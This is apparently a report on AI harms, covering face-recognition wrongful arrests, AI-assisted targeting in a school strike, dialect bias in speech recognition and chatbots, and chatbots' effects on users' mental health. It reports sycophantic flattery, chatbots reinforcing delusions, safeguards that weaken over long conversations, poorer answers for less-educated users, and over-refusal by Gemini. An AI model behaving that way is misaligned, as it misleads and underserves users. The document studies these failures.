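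Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead in November 2026. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the department already had a rule that a face recognition match could not establish identity, which would mean the detective ignored the rule.

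Reporters and lawyers knew of more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The true number is almost certainly higher, because police often don't disclose that they used a face search, and defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. Nobody publishes the number of searches that end in an arrest, so the share of these arrests that are wrongful is unknown.

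### The case for police use

Police forces argue that face searches help investigations that would otherwise stall. New York's police made 9,850 search requests in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. A possible match may not solve the case, but a name is valuable when detectives have no other leads.

The older methods are also unreliable. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69 per cent of the more than 375 American convictions that DNA evidence overturned, according to the Innocence Project, a legal charity. A face search that steered detectives away from a mistaken witness would prevent a wrongful arrest, but that benefit disappears when police use the search to choose whom to show the witness.

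The evidence for the tools is stronger in London. The Metropolitan Police scans passers-by with cameras and compares their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 it scanned about 3.1 million faces and received about 2,100 alerts, of which it counted ten as false. Wanted people are rare in a crowd, so the base rate was very low, but about 99.5 per cent of the alerts were still right because the false positive rate was only about three in a million. The police made 962 arrests and reported that none followed a false alert.

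The force compiled these figures itself, and eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Still, the figures show that a detector can work even when what it looks for is rare. The cameras were good, the watchlist was short compared with a national database, and an officer could compare the photograph with the person standing there. A detective who searches millions of licence photos for a match to a blurred face has none of these advantages.

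### Why a human check often fails

Almost every organisation in these cases could say that a person was involved somewhere. That person often had little chance of catching the error.

One problem is that comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. White, Dunn and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), showed people a photograph with the eight closest candidates a program had found, and asked them to pick the matching person or say that there was none. For adult faces, they were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who did such work every day were no better than students, possibly because people in this work seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Specially trained examiners had an error rate about 20 percentage points lower.

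Automation bias, which can also affect recruiters, makes the problem worse. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms by how likely they were to show cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

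| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better, but they were still wrong more than half the time when the machine was wrong. The test put no patients at risk, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. But they also had no queue of cases and no manager asking why they had overruled the software, pressures that are common at work.

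A human reviewer is useful only to the extent that their errors are unrelated to the system's. Reviewers are less independent when they see the system's answer first or see only the evidence it selected. In the welfare example, Dutch officials who received a high score with no explanation couldn't test the reasoning behind it, so the score itself could look like a reason for suspicion.

Review would work better if reviewers recorded a judgement before seeing the system's result, or if they needed evidence from a separate source, as Detroit now requires. Both take time, and organisations often buy the software to save time. Even a correct review does not help if it fails to reach the people who act, as happened with the cancelled weapons alert at Kenwood High School.

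### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed at least 123 children, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

In the Iran war, the United States used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and manage targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. At 1,000 targets a day, a process that identified 99 per cent of them correctly would still get about ten wrong each day.

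The immediate error behind the Minab school strike seems to have been an outdated record. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the site had changed, but military intelligence had not adequately updated its file. Software that uses such a file can pass on the mistake without malfunctioning.

How much AI contributed is disputed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an investigation in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military had not published its findings by late November, so accounts of them rest on leaks. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's summary, which lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, along with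 outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials gave O'Connor a partly compatible account of the war as a whole, saying that AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

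Even if Palantir is right that its code worked, the system could still have contributed to the deaths. An analyst using paper files with the same outdated record might have approved the same strike, in which case AI made little difference. But a slower campaign would have left more time to look at a recent picture of the site, and a larger civilian-protection staff might have asked for one. To decide between these accounts, investigators would need to know how the school entered the target list, what Maven displayed about it, who checked it, and for how long. The Pentagon has published none of this information.

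## Why do some groups get worse service or a demeaning portrayal?

Face recognition that makes more mistakes on Black faces can lead to an innocent person being jailed. Most effects of uneven accuracy are less severe but far more frequent. For example, speech recognition may make many more mistakes with one caller than another, or a chatbot may give a poorer answer to someone writing in a second language. These are called quality-of-service harms. Representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes, often have the same origins. When the training data includes little of what a group says about itself, the model learns about that group mostly from what other people say.

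### Where the gaps come from

Models learn from examples, so they tend to do worse on language, faces and bodies that are rare in their training data. African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites research that found it in only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in public collections of training text. Common filters for low-quality text also discard it more often than mainstream American English. More data helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Speech recognition for Irish still worked better for some dialects than others after researchers had balanced the dialects in its training data.

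People from outside a group often supply the labels that a model learns from. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) examined tweets that paid annotators had marked as offensive or harmless. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. New annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told the likely dialect.

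Human ratings can carry the same bias into chatbots, because developers train chatbots with reward models, which predict what human raters would prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes tests in which reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English and often gave them lower scores.

Developers can miss these problems if they look only at an average. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time for 90 per cent of its users and 60 per cent of the time for the other 10 per cent. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent, which seems good. An update could raise the average while making the system worse for the people it already served badly.

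| | Share of users | Accuracy before | Accuracy after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Minority | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that developers of speech recognition seldom look beyond average performance. The technical reports for ten families of systems described 61 evaluations on English speech, and only 12 took any account of accents. Even results broken down by dialect can hide differences between women and men. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) mentions tests in which speech recognition systems performed worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

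### Speech recognition since 2020

For *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken, was 35 for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers of both races said identical phrases, so it came mainly from differences in pronunciation, not vocabulary or grammar.

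Later tests have found lower error rates but no end to the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives these word error rates for speakers from the Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people:

| System | African American | White | Chicanx | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
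| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Amazon's system made fewer errors for its worst-served group than Apple's made for its best-served group. A hospital or court choosing transcription software could therefore reduce errors for Chicanx speakers more by switching suppliers than by waiting for one supplier to close the gap between groups.

Metzger and colleagues tested whether the gap is closing by itself. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of which included people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two sets. In one set, the error rate for the worst-served accent rose by 65 points from one system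 to the next.

That jump is less alarming than it sounds. The two systems came from different companies, and the later one was built to cover more than 1,000 languages, so users did not necessarily move from one to the other. Comparing the worst-served accent in each set also overstates the gaps a typical speaker would experience. Still, the comparison weakens the hope that bigger systems will solve the problem without anyone working on it.

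Mojarad and Tang used 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers to look for the features of speech that cause the errors. One was dropping "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and the other was shortening final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while a shortened consonant mostly affected the word it was in. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors linked to either feature.

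Transcription errors are often a minor nuisance, but they affect some groups more than others. Black Americans in a 2021 study led by Zion Mengesha said the errors made them feel the technology was not meant for them, and that they changed how they spoke to be understood.

### When a chatbot gives a worse answer

Chatbots can also fail when a user leaves out a verb, as speakers of some dialects do. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus wrongly answered 6 per cent of product questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" Without the "is", it searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69 per cent). The sample is small and software generated the dialect versions, but the fault is so specific that Amazon could probably have fixed it quickly after testing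 for it.

A user's fluency in English can also affect the quality of the writing they get from a chatbot. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of skill. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models with public weights, and another model graded the answers. The answers tended to mirror the requests' weak organisation and limited vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes. People who ask a chatbot for help because their English is weak may therefore get worse writing back than fluent users do.

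For each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request, on a four-point scale, the quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21 points. The effects of the request are modest, and part of them may not be unfair treatment, since a request with thinly developed ideas gives any helper less to work with. The grading model's scores also correlated only moderately with human scores (0.55).

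The accuracy of chatbots can differ between languages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), every model tested on news questions did worst in Hindi. Gemini 3 Flash got 90 per cent right in Hindi and 98 per cent in Russian, while GPT-5 got 75 per cent right in Hindi and 89 per cent in its best region. The figures compare regions as well as languages, so harder questions or less news coverage could explain part of the gap. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

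Chatbots may also give worse answers depending on what users say about themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6 per cent of science questions correctly with no biography, but 69.3 per cent when the biography described an Iranian with little education. Llama 3, a much smaller model, fell from 88.7 to 66.0 per cent, but it did almost as badly when the biography described a well-educated American. GPT-4 fell only from 96.2 to 95.4 per cent. Claude also refused to answer less-educated foreign users about 11 per cent of the time, compared with under 4 per cent when it had no biography, and some of its replies imitated broken English.

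The biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so they may have such a profile even if the user never wrote one. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that later Claude models still tended to be less accurate for users described as having a basic reading level. The size of such effects differed greatly between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy varied much less than that of two other Claude models. GPT-4's accuracy also stayed steady in the 2024 test, so large drops seem to be a fault of particular models rather than of all chatbots.

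### Clinical advice and a patient's identity

The largest test of medical advice is *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025). The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated race, income, housing, sexuality or gender identity. This produced more than 1.7 million answers.

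Models can give some groups worse medical advice by recommending too much care or too little. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for poorer patients. For some groups of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender patients, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered warranted. They also recommended urgent or invasive treatment more often for Black and homeless patients.

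How a patient writes can also affect the advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typing errors, stray spaces, and hesitant or dramatic wording to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. These changes made models 7 to 9 per cent more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. Together with the results on fluency, this suggests that patients who write English badly might be turned away slightly more often.

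Neither experiment involved patients waiting for care, and a doctor might have overruled the advice. Not every difference is bias, because some diseases are more common in some groups. That explanation is weak for differences by income, because a high income is not a medical reason for a scan.

### Harms to disabled people

Disabled people encounter many of these failures at once. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) reviewed 76 papers published since 2019. It found 175 descriptions of harm, sorted them with the five-category taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues, and grouped them into 48 patterns. Quality-of-service harms were the most numerous. One wheelchair user said that face-recognition login recognised their cat but not them, and that it usually worked if they got down on the floor.

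Standard measures can hide such problems. Deaf viewers told researchers that missing punctuation in captions bothered them more than misspelt words, but the word error rate normally ignores punctuation. A company could therefore improve its score without making its captions easier to follow.

Wang and colleagues also identified three patterns missing from the original taxonomy. A blind person who relies on a program to describe a photograph often can't check the description. An organisation may replace a human sign-language interpreter with cheap automatic translation, which appears to provide access but leaves Deaf people worse off. Systems may also treat disability purely as a medical defect, when many disabled people see it as partly caused by badly designed surroundings.

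The 175 descriptions show what researchers have studied, not how often each harm occurs. Nearly all the papers came from one computing publisher, and the first author did the labelling. The search required the word "disability", so it may have missed papers that used only more specific terms, such as "deafness" or "autism".

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing

The same review gives examples of representational harm. Image generators *stereotype* disabled people when they use a wheelchair as the main sign of disability. Text classifiers *demean* people with mental illness when they rate sentences that mention it as more toxic than similar sentences that don't. Chatbots *erase* people with invisible disabilities when they leave them out of stories about disabled people, even after a user has asked for them to be included.

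Other portrayals are harder to see because the group is never named. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models with tweets in African American English or standard American English. The models were asked what a person who says such things "tends to be", and the study compared how likely each model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" for each dialect.

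When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced words such as "passionate" and "intelligent", but when given only text in African American English, it produced "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Training with human feedback had improved what models said about African Americans when the group was named. It made no clear difference to what they associated with the dialect, so a developer who tested only for open racism would have concluded that the training had worked.

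The team then asked models to make decisions about the speakers. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of African American English speakers and 22.8 per cent of standard English speakers. They also matched African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs. The gaps are evidence of a prejudice that could affect real decisions, but they don't measure how often it does, because no court tries people this way.

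Crowdworkers translated 2,019 of the tweets into standard English and often made them more polite. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots* reports that the original contained more swear words than the translation in over 10 per cent of pairs, so a model might be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Swearing probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Hofmann and colleagues found similar patterns with unpaired tweets and in tests of single grammatical features, such as "ain't" or a dropped "is".

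*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs to test three models from 2024. Each model rated the tweets for 12 traits on a scale of 1 to 5. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the prejudice was still there, though mostly small to moderate. It was largest for how articulate the writer seemed, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations.

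Showing the models both dialect versions together generally widened the difference, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for this kind of comparison. Other Llama versions showed weaker effects, and fine-tuning one model to give both dialects equal scores improved results for some traits and worsened them for others.

### Whether a portrayal can be harmful in itself

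On one view, a demeaning portrayal harms a group only if it leads people to treat the group worse. The image search that ties "unprofessional hairstyles" to Black women would then do no harm if no employer ever acted on it.

There is evidence that a group's portrayal can affect how people treat its members. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that changing the share of women in image results for an occupation shifted people's estimates of how many women did the job by about 7 per cent. In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio found that male-dominated results for an unfamiliar occupation made people more inclined to hire a man for it.

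This view makes claims of harm testable. But one search result changes almost nothing, and nobody can trace a lost job to it, so every provider could say that its own images did no harm, even if the images from all providers together did a great deal.

Deborah Hellman instead argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that it is wrong to demean people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth, whether or not they feel hurt or lose anything. In Hellman's account, what counts as demeaning depends on history and social convention, not on anyone's intention, so the account can be applied to software output.

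A critic can reply that if harm is a setback to someone's interests, as Feinberg held, an insult without effects may be wrong but harmless. Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) suggests in response that people have an interest in being able to count on equal standing in public, and that visible contempt damages that standing even before anyone refuses them a job.

The dispute makes little practical difference when the person portrayed sees the output. A user whom Claude answered in mock broken English had reason to feel insulted, and distress is a harm on either view. The claim that a portrayal is harmful in itself is weakest when only one person sees the portrayal and it influences nobody, and much stronger when a search engine shows the same picture to millions.

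### When people disagree, or a correction misfires

Members of a group often disagree about what demeans them. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 4 per cent of Hispanic adults in the United States called themselves "Latinx", a term meant to include people of every gender. Of those who had heard of it, 75 per cent said people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population. A chatbot would therefore annoy many Hispanic users if it used the term by default, but it would fail those who had chosen the term if it never used it.

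Following a group's majority overrides the minorities within it, and letting outside annotators choose brings back the labelling problem. The system can ask the user when the user is the person being described, but that doesn't work for a picture of a crowd or a historical scene.

Google ran into this difficulty in February 2024. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for German soldiers in 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others got implausible versions of America's founding fathers. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also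 become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

The original aim of showing a variety of people was reasonable, because a request for "someone walking a dog" doesn't specify a race, and a system that always drew a white person would leave out everyone else. But images of German soldiers in 1943 should be historically accurate. Some critics complained that Gemini was erasing white people, and others that showing Black and Asian people in those uniforms obscured who had persecuted whom. More variety could not have resolved either complaint.

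Haq and Saldías found a less visible problem in two small models from Google and Alibaba, which they asked to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. When the user said "I'm Black Male", the models refused more often. When the user instead wrote in an imitation of African American English, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the reference text but also more negative in tone. The imitation was crude ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so real speakers might get different results. But the contrast suggests that safety training taught the models to react to the word "Black", and that this made them less useful to people who describe themselves with it.

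## Can talking to a chatbot harm the person using it?

Harm from chatbots can be hard to recognise because people choose to talk to them and many value the conversation. A chatbot may encourage someone to hurt themselves, or fail to discourage it. It may reinforce a delusion, a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. Users may depend on a chatbot so heavily that they neglect other people, or grieve when a company changes or withdraws it. A chatbot may give bad medical advice that leads someone to delay treatment or do something dangerous.

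Researchers have run randomised trials on emotional dependence and medical advice. They cannot ethically run one in which a chatbot encourages suicide or a delusion, so the evidence on those harms comes mainly from medical records, case reports and lawsuits. (Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

### How a conversation could become harmful

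Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched their own views to a correct one. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree with users *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because it was too flattering.

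A chatbot's agreement can be dangerous when a user believes, for example, that the neighbours are spying on them. The user may then state the belief more firmly, and the chatbot's next reply builds on the firmer version. A friend would probably interrupt this loop by doubting the story or changing the subject.

Human-like design may encourage people to confide in a chatbot and trust its replies. Some chatbots joke, express emotions and describe experiences they have never had. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour relationship-seeking. They used a language model to rate the behaviour in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the ratings rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

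Many users start confiding in a chatbot without planning to. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. They cite a survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for emotional support. A chatbot is available at any hour and never seems tired, so it is easy to start another conversation.

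Shi and colleagues also suspect that memory of earlier conversations strengthens attachment, but the evidence for this is weaker. Kirk and colleagues gave a model access to some users' earlier chats and not to others', and this made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the model.

Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A plausible reason is that a model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a long exchange in one tone can outweigh behavior it learned mainly from short conversations.

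### Why checking one reply at a time is not enough

Suppose 99.5 per cent of a chatbot's replies in risky conversations are safe. If failures are independent, a conversation of 300 replies has about a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.995^300) of including at least one unsafe reply. The chatbot would still look very safe in a test of single replies.

A message can also look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier ones. A request for help with a letter to relatives means something different if the user said the day before that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a separate model writes short, temporary notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

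In OpenAI's tests, these and related changes raised the rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 50 per cent in long conversations, and by 39 per cent when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The company did not publish the starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the replies are still unsafe. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent.

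A chatbot may harm someone without ever giving an unsafe reply. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of phoning a friend may get kind, sensible answers each time and still end up more isolated. Shi and colleagues therefore want regulators to look at how users change over weeks or months. They also propose limiting what a chatbot remembers from emotional conversations. That limit would need an exception for safety notes, or the chatbot could lose the context it needs to recognise a crisis.

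### Trials on loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use that caused problems elsewhere in life.

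On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users did somewhat better than text users, though this advantage faded among people who talked for longer.

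The most widely reported result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The preregistered research questions, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and topic, not amount of use. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

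The team also asked participants, before and after the four weeks, whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Shi and colleagues report the changes:

| Assigned topic | Preference for a person | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Free choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Random assignment makes it likely that the conversations caused these differences. But the participants only stated a preference, and may not have acted on it. Personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI the most, but produced less emotional dependence than free conversations. People can apparently come to see a chatbot as a good listener without feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

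Kirk and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt more attached, and their sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

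This experiment provides some of the best evidence on how people react to losing an AI companion, but participants had used the model for only a month. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for years may react much more strongly. Participants became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions, so a provider cannot assume that a chatbot is safe because its warmth seems restrained.

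A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), randomly assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. On average, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or the quality of their relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect. None of these trials could reliably detect severe harm that affects one user in several thousand.

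### Trials of therapy and medical advice

Chatbots built for treatment can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by about 6 points for those using Therabot and under 3 points for those on the waiting list.

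The comparison with a waiting list probably makes Therabot look more effective than it is, since any attention may help more than waiting. Researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in when someone was at risk. The result therefore supports supervised treatment but doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot is a safe therapist.

Ordinary companion chatbots may also have benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), and 3 per cent said the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know what those students would have done without it, but dismissing their accounts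 while accepting bereaved families' accounts of harm without question would be inconsistent.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to decide what to do about described symptoms. People given a general-purpose chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual methods, such as a web search. The trial did not find that chatbots caused injury, and it used invented cases and models that are now old.

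### Clinical records and case reports

Observational studies follow people for longer, but they make it harder to separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with people. Alternatively, people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the app. Both could be true if someone starts using a companion because they are lonely and then becomes lonelier.

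*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a search of the records of about 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, which found 38 whose chatbot use may have worsened their condition, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians rarely ask about chatbots and may not record the answer. It could also be lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot about a delusion that would have developed anyway.

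In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was talking to her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs include replies that supported this belief. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so the logs make it plausible that the chatbot contributed but cannot show how much.

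*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and after three months he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The bromide almost certainly made him ill, but the doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or mentioned it in another context.

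### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI published the first large-scale estimates of distress among chatbot users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The estimates come from software that searches conversations for warning signs.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week |
|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
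| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

OpenAI estimates that in every million weekly ChatGPT users, about 1,500 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 700 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap. OpenAI warns that its software wrongly flags some conversations, as searches for rare events tend to, and that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

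The figures measure how many users seem to be in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. About 5 per cent of American adults report serious suicidal thoughts each year, so many users of a very large service will have such thoughts even if the service has no effect on anyone. Some may go to ChatGPT for help and get it. A rise in the figures could mean that ChatGPT was making people worse, that more people in distress had started using it, or that the software had become better at recognising them. The estimate for emotional attachment is closer to a measure of harm because it concerns users' relationship with ChatGPT itself, but the software still detects only potential signs.

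The quality of the replies is more relevant to harm. OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65 per cent less often after clinicians helped to revise the replies. But it did not publish how often they still fell short in ordinary use. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 91 per cent of the time and its predecessor 77 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use.

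### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot character and that the app lacked adequate protection for children.

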